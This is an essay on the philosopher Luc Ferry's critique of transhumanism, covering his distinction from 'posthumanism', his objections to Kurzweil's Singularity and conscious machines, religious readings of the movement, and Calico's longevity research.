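# Luc Ferry's critique of Silicon Valley transhumanism, Kurzweil and the Singularity

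## Luc Ferry and the two kinds of transhumanism he separates

Transhumanism is the project of using technology to improve human capacities and lengthen healthy life, not only to cure disease. Its adherents include biologists who study ageing, philosophers who defend genetic improvement, and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and Google engineer who expects humans to merge with superior machines around 2045. The French philosopher Luc Ferry supports its aims of lengthening healthy life and repairing faulty genes, but rejects its hopes of immortality, of minds copied onto computers and of machines that feel. He now calls these hopes "posthumanism". Deprez, writing on the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois in La Vie des idées (2018), distinguishes three uses of the word. Some authors use it as a synonym for transhumanism, others mean a later state of humanity that has nothing in common with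 ours, and others, influenced by French theory and gender studies, mean a way of thinking that no longer puts the human at the centre. Ferry's use is closest to the second.

Ferry, born in 1951, trained in philosophy and political science and taught at several French universities. He was minister of education from May 2002 to March 2004, under President Jacques Chirac. English readers may know him from *A Brief History of Thought*. He is a secular humanist, and in the early 1990s he attacked deep ecology for giving nature a moral standing he thought it lacked. That view explains much of his sympathy for transhumanism, since he sees nothing sacred in the human genome either.

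### The book of 2016

Ferry (2016), in *La révolution transhumaniste*, starts from an April 2015 experiment in which Chinese geneticists tried to "improve" the genomes of eighty-three human embryos. He asks how far this can go, whether parents will one day choose a child's character, intelligence or height, and whether medicine will hold off old age and death. He writes that web giants such as Google fund much of the research and that it is not yet regulated.

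The introduction to the Spanish edition, *La revolución transhumanista* (2017), outlines three chapters. The first builds an "ideal type" of transhumanism, a deliberately simplified portrait of the movement's typical features that no single member need match. The second sets "bioprogressives" against "bioconservatives" and discusses three well-known opponents of enhancement, Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas. The third covers Uber, Airbnb and the rest of the so-called collaborative economy. Ferry admits that pairing this economy with transhumanism looks odd, but he argues that both rely on the same digital technologies and both turn what people once accepted as fate into a choice.

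Ferry concludes by arguing for regulation. He thinks it is untenable either to forbid everything in the name of an untouchable human nature or to allow everything that science makes possible. He wants intelligent, well-adjusted limits set at the international level. Sara Parra Ferreras, in her review *La Revolución Transhumanista* (2021), takes this to be the condition on which everything else in the book depends. Murilo Vilaça, a researcher at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, agrees that regulation is needed but remarks in *Transumanismo* (2022) that Ferry proposes no actual scheme.

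### From repair to enhancement

Ferry writes that for most of its history, medicine worked with two categories, the normal and the pathological. Illness disturbed the body's order, and the doctor restored it. Enhancement instead raises a human capacity above its normal level. Ferry thinks the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science (NBIC) will probably change medicine and the economy more in forty years than they changed in the previous four thousand.

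The boundary between therapy and enhancement has never been clear. Cosmetic surgery treats no disease, and vaccines are hard to classify. Transhumanists like to compare two men who are both 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. If both suffer from their height, they argue, a doctor has no reason to treat only the first, because the suffering matters morally and the label "pathological" does not.

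Ferry uses the term "therapeutic augmentation" for cases in which doctors set out to treat a disease and end up joining a human being to a machine, and he regards it as plainly desirable. His example is a retinal chip. About 40,000 people in France have retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that gradually blinds them. A German company developed a microchip to implant behind the retina. The chip converts light into electrical signals, amplifies them and sends them through an electrode to the retina, and from there they follow the optic nerve to the brain as usual. Ferry cites an Englishwoman, blind since childhood, who had never seen her two daughters' faces. After the operation, she compared herself to a child on Christmas Day.

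*L'éternité et après*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reads the example differently. It asks what would happen if people could obtain the vision of an eagle, and suggests that the chip tells us more about Ferry's fears than about a real danger. Ferry expresses no such fear about the chip. He immediately adds that if surgeons could one day repair defective genes in an embryo, there would be no reasonable grounds for refusing. The eagle is still a useful contrast, because the chip restores part of a sense the patient has lost, while eagle vision would exceed the ability of any human eye.

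Ferry judges a technique by whether it makes human beings more human, and therefore better, or dehumanises us by engineering a new species, the posthumans. The chip passes this test easily, so having a machine in the body is not enough to make someone posthuman. Where Ferry draws the line depends on his view that humans have no fixed nature to violate. He places the acceptable kind of transhumanism in a line of humanists from Pico della Mirandola to Condorcet, for whom the distinguishing feature of humans is their ability to keep perfecting themselves without limit. The test therefore allows extensive biological change, but this makes it hard to say where the posthuman begins. A being with a redesigned body that still chose freely and still learned would seem to pass, even if a biologist classed it as a new species.

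Ferry asks his readers to separate real scientific projects from the ideologies, some of them "terrifying", that accompany them, rather than declare themselves for or against transhumanism. He writes in *La revolución transhumanista* that speaking of a transhumanist "nightmare" is as profoundly stupid as speaking of transhumanist happiness or salvation. Interacció's *Revolució transhumanista, nova revolució industrial*, a summary on a Catalan cultural site, reports this double criticism accurately. Others have placed him on one side or the other. The reviewer who wrote about eagles describes a very humanist Ferry and shares his "fears and reservations". A second article in the same newspaper, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Transhumanisme, un cauchemar annoncé* ("Transhumanism, a nightmare foretold"), counts him among the movement's supporters and finds his position rather worrying. In Algeria,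 Imane Khellaf's doctoral thesis *الإنسانیة المتحولة* ("Transhumanism", 2025) calls him the movement's godfather in France, but also sets out what he warns against and refuses.

### Eight features and a dividing line

The portrait in the first chapter of the 2016 book has eight features. In Vilaça's summary they are:

1. a eugenics that leaves the choice to the individual;
2. antinaturalism, the view that humans may alter their biological nature;
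3. the quest for immortality;
4. confidence that science and technology can solve the problems of human existence;
5. a rationalism that is materialist, determinist and atheist;
6. a utilitarian and libertarian ethics, with ties to both neoliberalism and social democracy;
7. a mixture of deconstruction, egalitarianism, concern for animals and concern for the environment;
8. an appeal to prudence, democracy and open discussion.

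Some of these fit together poorly, as expected in a composite. Vilaça argues that the portrait is simplified and sometimes false, since a transhumanist need not be an atheist and transhumanists do not suppose that science will settle every human question. He also objects to describing transhumanism as an ideology that developed in the United States, when many of its leading thinkers have worked at Oxford. An ideal type can remain valid even if a few members do not fit it, so the point about atheism does not by itself invalidate the portrait.

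Ferry distinguishes biological transhumanism from cybernetic posthumanism. Biological transhumanists "simply" want to improve the species without giving up its humanity. Cybernetic posthumanists, like Kurzweil, favour manufacturing a new species, possibly combined with machines that would be far stronger and more intelligent than we are. The first group continues a certain humanism, while the second breaks with humanism in all its forms. Vilaça accepts that a person can be a transhumanist without being a posthumanist, but denies that either position is directed against the human.

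In 2016, however, Ferry still counted both groups as transhumanists. He wrote that transhumanism *divides into* two great camps, and he named Kurzweil as the representative of the second.

### Six ideas in 2023

Seven years later, Ferry returned to the definition as guest author in a Brazilian law journal. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, Ferry (2023) explains that the project has grown richer since his book and that new criticisms of it call for a fuller account, so this time he gives six ideas.

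The first aim is to add a medicine of enhancement to the medicine of repair. The argument is that if it is acceptable to genetically modify maize or wheat to resist flood or drought, there is no reason to refuse human beings a comparable improvement. The second aim, which Ferry calls the heart of the project, is to extend youth and health, at first to 130, 140 or perhaps 150 years. He distinguishes longevity, the longest a human can live, from life expectancy at birth, which is an average. Life expectancy has risen greatly over three centuries, but nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

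The third idea is political. Welfare states have fought economic and social inequality, and transhumanists now want to fight natural inequality as well, because the "genetic lottery" is blind, amoral and unjust. When a child is born with a genetic disease, nature has "bugged", and neither the parents nor God is to blame. Ferry would count it as progress if human will could correct the error. He sums this up as "from chance to choice", a phrase he takes from the title of an English book.

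The fourth idea is the premise that nature is not sacred and is a bad moral model. Natural selection eliminates the weak, the sick and the old, and the antelope with a broken leg is the first to be eaten. On this view, pensions, free health care and the protection of disabled people go against nature and are better for it. So if gene editing can replace the single mutated gene behind a child's disease, doctors should use it. Ferry extends the argument from repair to enhancement. He sees no reason to decline a better heart than the one he inherited if medicine could give him one.

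The fifth idea is autonomy. Transhumanism lets people decide more for themselves, much as they did when marriage for love replaced marriages arranged by parents. Ferry adds that the law must still regulate transhumanism, and that he distrusts private companies that grow too powerful for political control. The sixth idea, the "impossible quest for immortality", differs from the other five because it describes what transhumanism is *not*. Ferry assigns immortality, minds on USB sticks and artificial consciousness to "posthumanist delirium".

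Ferry expects the charge of eugenics and answers it when discussing the third idea. He concedes that the word applies in a sense, but argues that past eugenics eliminated the weakest, while this one would do the exact opposite by repairing the injustices that nature inflicts on them. This answer works against the comparison with Nazism, which annoys him most, but less well against the milder worry about selection. In 2016 he cited a figure of 97 per cent for pregnant women who choose abortion on learning that they might have a child with Down's syndrome, and took it as proof that a certain "liberal eugenics" was no longer taboo. Although such a choice coerces nobody, it does not repair anyone. Ferry's friend, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville, writes in a foreword for the Institut Diderot (2023) that posthumanism resembles a new kind of eugenics. Ferry himself was quite willing to put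 the word at the head of his account of transhumanism in 2016.

### What changed between the two definitions

In 2016 Ferry wrote that transhumanists considered the therapeutic model of medicine obsolete. Vilaça objected that they regard therapy as one form of enhancement among others, so they have no motive to abandon it and want to complement it with further techniques. By 2023 Ferry had corrected his claim and was describing their view the same way. He writes that there is "of course" no question of giving up therapeutic medicine, with millions still dying of cancer each year, and his heading for the first idea uses the verb "complement".

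Ferry's treatment of immortality changed more. In 2016 he listed it as the third feature of transhumanism and treated it with some patience. He reported that some biologists thought it an illusion and granted that there had been no real advance so far, but held that ruling out a large extension of life in advance would be an ideological position. He wondered whether people who could die only by accident, murder or suicide would still want to work, learn or have children. By 2019 he was separating the two kinds of transhumanism more sharply. In the abstract of *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?*, Ferry (2019) says he will distinguish transhumanism "carefully" from posthumanism, which rests on the hypothesis of strong AI, meaning a conscious machine. In 2023 he dismissed the hope of immortality as a ridiculous fantasy and described those who hold such views as marginal figures and Dr Strangeloves,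 a tiny minority whom the media notice because fear sells.

Ferry's new division has some merit, because whether people can live to 130 in good health is a question for biologists and does not depend on whether a mind could run on a computer. A critic who refutes the idea of a mind on a computer has not shown that longer lives are impossible, and Ferry is right to complain when opponents attack the easier claim instead.

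But the 2023 version describes the movement less well than the one it replaced. Ferry gives no count of believers to support "tiny minority", and numbers are a poor measure of influence here anyway. In 2016 he had introduced Kurzweil as president of Singularity University, which he called the great transhumanist research centre, backed by Google's money. In 2023 he still says that the technology giants steer transhumanism with billions of dollars. A few people with that kind of backing are hardly an anecdote. Ferry's basis for selecting ideas has also changed. His 2016 ideal type was meant to account for the movement's deep internal disagreements, whereas the six ideas of 2023 are those he finds solid enough to discuss seriously. That is a fair way to identify the transhumanism he is prepared to defend, but it doesn't show that the rest was never transhumanism.

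The new distinction is also less sharp than the vocabulary suggests. Deprez, in La Vie des idées, separates immortality, or living for ever, from "amortality", or not dying of illness or old age. The people Ferry imagined in 2016, who die only by accident or violence, are amortal in this sense. His transhumanists of 2023 want to delay natural death "as much as possible", which differs from amortality only in degree. Some critics ignore the distinction anyway. CNRS Le journal's *Transhumanisme* recalls that *L'Express* greeted the 2016 book with a headline about living 300 years, and dismisses both that prospect and the "death of death" as fantasy. The distinction is real for uploaded minds and conscious machines, because no extension of the lifespan, however long, would produce either. But giving these hopes a different name does not refute them, and Ferry needs a separate argument against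 the materialism from which he thinks Kurzweil's hopes derive.

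## Kurzweil's Singularity: conscious machines and a promise of salvation

Kurzweil made his case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to design a better one, so the work goes faster each time. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

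In *La revolución transhumanista*, Ferry gives a simplified version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, ten doublings in fifteen years multiply the starting power by 1,024, and almost twenty-seven in the forty years from 2005 to 2045 multiply it by about 107 million. Kurzweil thinks the doubling time itself shrinks. By his reckoning, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by the early 2000s. Forty yearly doublings would multiply the starting power by about 1.1 trillion, roughly ten thousand times more than at Ferry's rate.

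Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that ten quadrillion calculations per second would match the working of a human brain. If that estimate was a thousand times too low, ten more doublings of computing power would make up the difference, delaying his forecast by only ten or fifteen years. But intelligence also requires software, and Kurzweil assumed that scientists would learn enough from scanning the brain to write it. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that neither software nor brain science improves at the pace of computer chips, and that the brain becomes harder to explain the more closely scientists study it. They had a point about the brain, but the AI systems of the 2020s learned from enormous quantities of text and other data, and their makers did not need to explain the brain first.

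Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His criterion is a demanding version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $10,000 each on whether a machine would pass by that date. In the 2030s, he expects microscopic robots in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers elsewhere, until most of their thinking takes place outside the biological brain. He also expects mind uploading, scanning a brain in enough detail to recreate the person's mind on a computer. By 2045, the date he gives for the Singularity, he expects the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. In 2024 he kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

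### Ferry's objection

Ferry objects to conscious machines rather than fast ones. In his terms, weak AI performs tasks without experiencing anything, while strong AI would have consciousness and emotions. Many people use "strong AI" in much the same way. The Spanish philosopher Ernesto Baltar complains in *La inteligencia artificial y la enseñanza de la filosofía* (2025) that public debate about AI takes the possibility of conscious, self-aware machines for granted. Kurzweil, however, used "strong AI" in 2005 for machine intelligence at or above the human level. Ferry and Kurzweil can therefore disagree about strong AI while talking about different things.

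Ferry gives his reasons most compactly in the last of his six ideas of 2023. He does not number his steps, and he leaves the third unstated, but the argument runs like this:

1. The posthuman hope, a mind on a USB stick or a new intelligent species, requires strong AI.
2. Belief in strong AI requires materialist monism, the view that mind and body are one physical thing, so that a person is already a complex living machine.
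3. Monism is false, or at least nobody has proved it.
4. The posthuman hope is therefore a fantasy.

Everything depends on the third step, and Ferry says very little in its favour. He attributes to the monists an argument he calls "fort (et bête)", strong and stupid (*bête* can also mean simple). They say that if someone destroys your brain, you will think much less well and have great trouble finding what you call your soul. Ferry does not answer this and moves on to a second argument, that consciousness once emerged from lifeless matter in the "primordial soup", so engineers will certainly produce it one day by connecting enough artificial neurons. He responds to the whole line of thought by saying that he does not believe this "far-fetched hypothesis" for a second.

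One reply to the argument from brain damage is that it shows only that thinking depends on the brain, not that thinking is brain activity. In his 1898 lecture *Human Immortality*, the American philosopher William James suggested that the brain might transmit thought rather than produce it, as a prism transmits light. If the prism breaks, the colours disappear, though the light came from elsewhere. But this reply suits a believer in souls much better than a secular humanist like Ferry. Its defender must also explain why damage to one small area can remove an ability as specific as recognising faces.

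Vilaça notes that the second chapter of the 2016 book ends with thoughts on the limits of transhumanist materialism. Ferry also argues against materialism in *A Brief History of Thought*, where he accuses materialists of contradicting themselves, because they hold that nature and history determine what everyone thinks, yet are convinced that they reached this view freely. He compares them to a man who says he was in a shipwreck that left no survivors. The comparison is unfair because the man's statement cannot be true if he is there to make it, whereas a belief can have causes and still be true. A pocket calculator has no freedom and still adds correctly. Ferry is attacking determinism here, so someone could agree with him about freedom and still think that the brain does the thinking.

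The second step is no stronger, since one can accept either monism or strong AI without the other. The American philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980, accepted that brains cause minds but denied that running a program could be enough to produce one. A monist can therefore reject conscious computers. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that physics alone cannot account for experience, but also that a machine organised in the same way as a brain would be conscious. Ferry describes people who believe in uploading as materialists, but Kurzweil himself fits that description poorly. In his 2024 book he sides with a view he takes from Chalmers, that consciousness resembles a basic force of the universe, one that complex information processing awakens.

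To call uploading a "fantasy", Ferry would also need the stronger version of his third step, because if monism is merely unproved, then so is uploading. He was cautious in 2016 about much longer lives, and he gives no reason for not being equally cautious about conscious machines. The monists overreach in the other direction. Matter once produced conscious animals, over billions of years and out of living cells, but this does not make it "certain" that engineers will do the same with silicon.

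### Ability and consciousness

The first step is correct about uploading. If nobody is conscious inside the computer, the person has not survived, however well the program imitates her. But Ferry could have used a better objection. Even if the copy is conscious, the original may still be alive beside the scanner, and it would be odd to tell her that she has moved into the computer. Kurzweil admits this difficulty in his 2005 book and prefers a gradual route, in which artificial parts replace the brain's functions little by little and there is no moment when the old person stops existing. Whether this preserves the person or only hides her disappearance is a question about identity, which a critic can raise without refuting monism.

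Machines that design better machines, outthink every human expert and transform human life would satisfy Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity even if they experienced nothing. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1965 purely in terms of what machines could do.

A mathematical result from 2026 shows that an AI's abilities can advance a long way without settling whether it is conscious. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. He wrote it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification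 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the same one already stated in Mathlib, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody has yet understood the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Claude proved together what no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years. The checkers did not need to know whether Claude was aware of anything, because their verdict would have been the same either way.

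In Ferry's vocabulary, a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but feels nothing is "weak" AI. This fits his definition, but it makes the word a poor guide to what such a system can do or how much it may change people's lives. The Spanish philosopher Juan Arana (2026) identifies the same difficulty in a paper for Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. He writes that nobody now seriously doubts that engineers have built intelligent machines, and that their success has exposed an ambiguity.

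In *IA quelqu'un ?*, the French novelist Loïc Hecht (2026) describes using ChatGPT as an editorial assistant while writing a novel. He already thought the machine beat people at almost every cognitive task imaginable, yet he heard nothing in its "voice" to suggest that someone was there. He began to wonder after a conversation in which it seemed to confide in him. The tone of the exchange, rather than any new feat of intelligence, made the difference. In 2005, Kurzweil accepted that no objective test could settle whether a machine is conscious, but he predicted that people would believe machines were conscious once they claimed to be and did so convincingly. He may well be right about what people will believe. Hecht's experience is evidence of how persuasive the machine was, but he could have had the same experience if the machine felt nothing.

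By 2025, Ferry was treating machine consciousness and immortality as separate questions. The publisher's summary of Ferry (2025), *IA*, a book about whether AI will replace humans or complement them, starts with the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It describes this as the first time a machine "without a soul" surpassed human intelligence in its purest form. According to the summary, large language models now produce texts, images and videos far better than the most talented humans can, and most researchers in the field are convinced that an artificial general intelligence able to surpass us in every domain will appear within the next decade. The book then addresses seven questions, including companies without employees, AI in the arts, "Conscious machines?" and "Towards immortality?"

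The emphasis has changed considerably since 2023, when Ferry could dismiss Kurzweil by talking about USB sticks and artificial emotions. According to the 2025 summary, most AI researchers expect machines that outperform people at everything within a few years of Kurzweil's date. Ferry can still say that such machines will not be conscious, and nothing in the Riemann proof contradicts him. But his argument about monism then applies only to uploading and artificial feeling, not to the forecast for 2029 or most of the one for 2045. Separating ability from consciousness also weakens Kurzweil's case, because even a steep rise in machines' ability cannot show that anyone would survive being uploaded.

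### Prophets and salvation

Ferry also describes the movement in religious language. In the introduction to the 2016 book, he lists its sages and its "prophets". The list ends with *clérigos* (clergy) in the Brazilian edition and *intelectuales* in the Spanish one. Both words probably translate the French *clercs*, which can mean either clergy or intellectuals, as it does the latter in Julien Benda's *La trahison des clercs*. The reference to clergy may therefore come more from the Brazilian translator than from Ferry, but "prophets" appears in both editions.

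Vilaça thinks that this wording prejudges the question. An author might defend the claim that transhumanism is a kind of religion, he says, but Ferry slips it into his opening pages without evidence, where a newcomer will take it for description. Vilaça warns readers of a "risk of bias". He also notes that a transhumanist need not be an atheist, and it is harder to present a movement as a substitute for religion if some of its members already have one. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which American believers founded in 2006, is a clear example.

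Vilaça is right about the lack of evidence, but Ferry's remark about salvation is more sympathetic to transhumanists than it sounds. Comte-Sponville had told him that old age and death could not count as diseases. Ferry replies that almost everyone would rather not grow old, and asks why we shouldn't treat ageing and death as evils to get rid of if we can. He adds that religions and myths have taught for thousands of years that immortality is the highest ideal of salvation. He is using religion to show that the transhumanists' wish is an ordinary human one. He doesn't use "salvation" as an insult, since in *A Brief History of Thought* he defines philosophy itself as a search for salvation without God.

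Kurzweil provides better evidence for the charge of messianism. In 2005 he wrote that evolution moves towards what people have meant by God without ever reaching it, and he called the freeing of thought from biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". He also accused traditional religion of making excuses for death. When the writer George Gilder described his views as a substitute for lost faith, Kurzweil granted the resemblance but said he had reached them by studying technological trends, not by looking for a new creed. This is a reasonable defence of his dated forecasts, since anyone can check in 2029 whether a machine has passed the test, and resembling prophecy doesn't make a forecast false. The defence is weaker for the hope of living on as a program, which no trend in computing can confirm.

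Others take the comparison with religion much further than Ferry does. In *The false religion of transhumanism*, the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín calls the movement a death cult that treats a simulation of life as the real thing. He condemns both the wish to "edit humanity" and the wish to "delete death", whereas Ferry welcomes much of the editing. A text from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economic forum, draws on the philosopher Gabrielle Halpern's 2026 book about AI and God and compares AI itself to a divinity "without clergy" and prompts to prayers.

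### Will the churches resist?

Ferry expected religions to lead the resistance to genetic modification of human beings, but he also expected them to fail. He wrote in 2016 that they already oppose assisted reproduction, and that this stops hardly anyone, even among believers. He thought the wish to escape suffering, illness and death would soon outweigh their objections.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that campaigns against new technologies, thinks Ferry has misjudged the churches. Its *Écrasons l'infâme* names him among the many people who imagine that the Catholic Church will fight transhumanism as a rival faith. The group suspects that this belief helps the movement by letting transhumanists dismiss every opponent as a religious reactionary. It reports that Catholics are instead building bridges to transhumanism. The Catholic University of Lille held a seminar series on the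 subject in 2016 and 2017 and invited the president of the French transhumanist association. Near Grenoble, a Jesuit physicist told a small audience that nothing in Scripture forbids people to transform their bodies, and that the promise of salvation extends even to souls uploaded to the internet.

The group's main example is Jean-Marc Moschetta, an aerospace engineer and theologian who lectured to the Dominicans of Toulouse in February 2017. Moschetta reads Genesis as the story of an unfinished creation, in which God gives humans the task of healing and completing the world, and their own bodies are also unfinished. On this reading, enhancement could be part of God's plan. But he also says that the Church may eventually condemn transhumanism, and that Christian hope goes well beyond "augmentation". These examples show that some Catholics are interested in transhumanism, so religious opposition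 is not unanimous, but they don't show that the Church now supports it. They also don't weaken Ferry's forecast much, since he never expected religious opposition to last.

Recent Catholic responses to AI are mixed as well. AgoraVox TV's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has called for AI to be "disarmed". The opening speaker at a French Catholic gathering wanted to approach AI first of all "under the sign of hope" (Semaines sociales, 2026). Both were talking about AI in general, and a believer can welcome or fear AI without taking a view on uploaded minds.

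The group's historical argument is more awkward for Ferry. The group credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. It also draws on the French scholar Pierre Musso, who traces the faith in industry from medieval monasteries to workshops and then factories, as efficiency gradually took God's place. The group calls the last stage a "cult of the Mother Machine". A movement can have religious origins without being religious today, as a university can. But the humanist ancestry that Ferry claims for transhumanism is less secular than his argument requires. In Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and must shape himself.

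## Google, Calico and the "death of death"

The French surgeon and internet entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre popularised the phrase "death of death" with his book *La mort de la mort* (2011), which predicted that genetics, nanotechnology and computing would together push back death. The phrase has a Christian past, and Alexandre gave medicine the role that the English Puritan John Owen had given Christ in *The Death of Death in the Death of Christ* (1648).

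Google soon made two decisions that commentators often link to this hope. In December 2012 it hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering, and in September 2013 its co-founder Larry Page announced Calico (short for California Life Company), a company to study ageing. *Time* magazine asked on its cover whether Google could "solve death" (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). In *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, the German philosopher Metzinger (2017) mentions Kurzweil's job and Calico in the same sentence and calls transhumanism one of the latest forms of an old self-deception about death. But Google hired Kurzweil to work on machine learning and language, and his team later helped Gmail suggest replies to emails. Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, runs Calico.

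### What Calico has produced

Calico (2026) says its mission is to understand the biology that controls human ageing and to use that knowledge to help people lead "longer and healthier lives". It does not promise immortality or name a target age. This mission is very close to the part of transhumanism that Ferry defends.

Calico's drugs so far target particular diseases. The best known, fosigotifator, acts on the integrated stress response, which biologists have linked to ageing. In January 2025, Calico (2025) announced that the drug had missed its main goal in a trial on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Patients who took it for 24 weeks did not decline significantly more slowly than patients on a placebo. Later that year the drug company AbbVie ended its eleven-year partnership with Calico, in which it had invested $1.75 billion by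 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*.

Fosigotifator has done better against vanishing white matter disease, a very rare inherited disorder that destroys part of the brain and often appears between the ages of two and six. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it "breakthrough" status based on preliminary evidence, but no regulator has approved it for any use. Calico's lead product is now an antibody for an inherited kidney disease, according to BIO International Convention's *Calico Life Sciences* (2026). The antibody was in phase 2, the middle stage of human testing, when AbbVie left, according to pharmaphorum's *AbbVie exits alliance with Alphabet biotech Calico; report*. In May 2026 Calico partnered with Nexo Therapeutics to look for more drugs against age-related diseases.

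After thirteen years, Calico has no approved drug and no evidence that it can lengthen a human life. This record falls short of the expectations raised by *Time*'s cover, but it is fairly ordinary for a biotechnology company working on hard diseases.

### An average and a record

Ferry insists on the difference between life expectancy and longevity because people often mistake progress in one for progress in the other. Suppose that half the children in a village die at the age of one and the rest live to 80. Life expectancy at birth is about 40. If doctors save all the infants, it doubles to 80, though nobody lives longer than the oldest villagers did before. Something similar happened in France, where life expectancy rose from about 25 years in the mid-eighteenth century to 45 in 1900 and more than 80 today. The record for the longest life has hardly moved by comparison. Jeanne Calment died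 in 1997 at 122, and the next oldest person on record reached 119. The 130 to 150 healthy years that Ferry mentions would therefore require slowing ageing itself, which better hygiene and vaccines have never done.

As people age, their chance of dying within a year rises, doubling roughly every eight years for most of adult life. Calico's researchers reported in 2018 that naked mole-rats, burrowing African rodents that can live for more than thirty years, show no such rise. If humans kept a constant yearly risk of one in a thousand, they would live for 1,000 years on average, and more than a third would live longer than that. They would still die eventually. The biologist Jean-Didier Vincent told Ferry that people would then die by accident, like the pieces of grandmother's tea set that somebody clumsily breaks now and then.

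In *La revolución transhumanista*, Ferry says the "death of death" is not yet on the agenda, but considerably extending human life is scientifically conceivable. By 2023, his answer on immortality was "Évidemment pas!" ("Obviously not!"). But he presents lifespans of 130 to 150 years only as an aim "to begin with" and does not say why medicine would stop there.

Others see a longer life as a step towards living forever. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey speaks of an "escape velocity", at which each year of research would add more than a year to people's remaining lives. Kurzweil and his doctor, Terry Grossman, tell readers of their health manual *Transcend* that they can "live long enough to live forever". According to The New York Review of Books, their programme of diet, exercise and supplements aims for immortality rather than longevity. More recently, Bettelheim and Owens (2026),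 in *Biohub partners up in bid to map cells*, quote the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who thinks that our species is now "transitioning to don't die". Ferry can reject this and still want people to reach 150, but his disagreement with Johnson is about how far the same research can go.

### Who has to prove what

In 2016 Ferry admitted that biologists had results only in fungi and fruit flies. He relied instead on the burden of proof, which he says the transhumanists reverse. The argument is that, after all that biologists have discovered since Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, nobody could claim that delaying the end of life is definitively impossible. He adds that nobody knows whether it is possible.

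This is a good answer to anyone who says "never", but not to someone who merely doubts that people will reach 150, which is all most sceptics need to say. Anyone who predicts a change this large normally has to supply the evidence. Drug regulators likewise required Calico to show that fosigotifator slowed ALS, rather than requiring anyone else to show that it couldn't.

Ferry would have done better to cite the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who later joined Calico to lead its research on ageing. In 1993 her laboratory reported that a mutation in a single gene doubled the lifespan of a small worm. Lifespan is evidently not fixed in every animal, but a worm that normally lives for about three weeks is very different from a human being.

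The same worms also illustrate an objection from the French geneticist Axel Kahn, which Ferry reports and accepts as fair. Kahn argues that an organism is a whole, so improving it in one respect risks unbalancing it in others, perhaps catastrophically. In 2004 Gordon Lithgow and colleagues kept the long-lived mutants together with normal worms, and the mutants died out within a few generations because they produced fewer offspring early in life. A person might well accept that trade-off. Kahn's objection is a strong reason to look for side effects, but it does not show that every way of slowing ageing must fail.

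The French neuroscientists Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani are blunter. In CNRS Le journal, they dismiss as fantasy the *L'Express* headline about Ferry's book, with its promise of 300-year lives. They agree that research on ageing has made real advances, but not nearly enough to make such long lives possible. Scientists have learned a great deal about the brain in fifty years but have produced few treatments, and millions of people still lose their independence to neurodegenerative diseases. Ferry concedes much of this. He expects the brain to remain the hardest organ to rejuvenate, and the highest figure he gave in 2023 was 150 years. Tritsch and Mariani have good grounds for what they say about present medicine. But when they call ageing "inescapable", they are claiming that it can never be overcome, and it is fair to put Ferry's question about the burden of proof to them.

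### Yamanaka's cells

Ferry's main scientific example in 2023 is the work of the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka. In 2006 Yamanaka and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi took 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and inserted them into mouse skin cells. By removing genes from the set, they found that four were enough to return the cells to a "pluripotent" state, in which they can become any type of cell in the body. The team did the same with human cells in 2007, the year Ferry gives. Ferry concludes that scientists can reverse the ageing of cells as well as delay it, and that people who dismiss longevity research as a fantasy for American billionaires are completely wrong.

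Ferry is broadly right that old cells can be rejuvenated, although Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for reprogramming mature cells, not for rejuvenating them. In 2011 a team in Montpellier reprogrammed skin cells from very old donors, including centenarians. The new cells grown from these reprogrammed cells had lost several of the usual signs of age.

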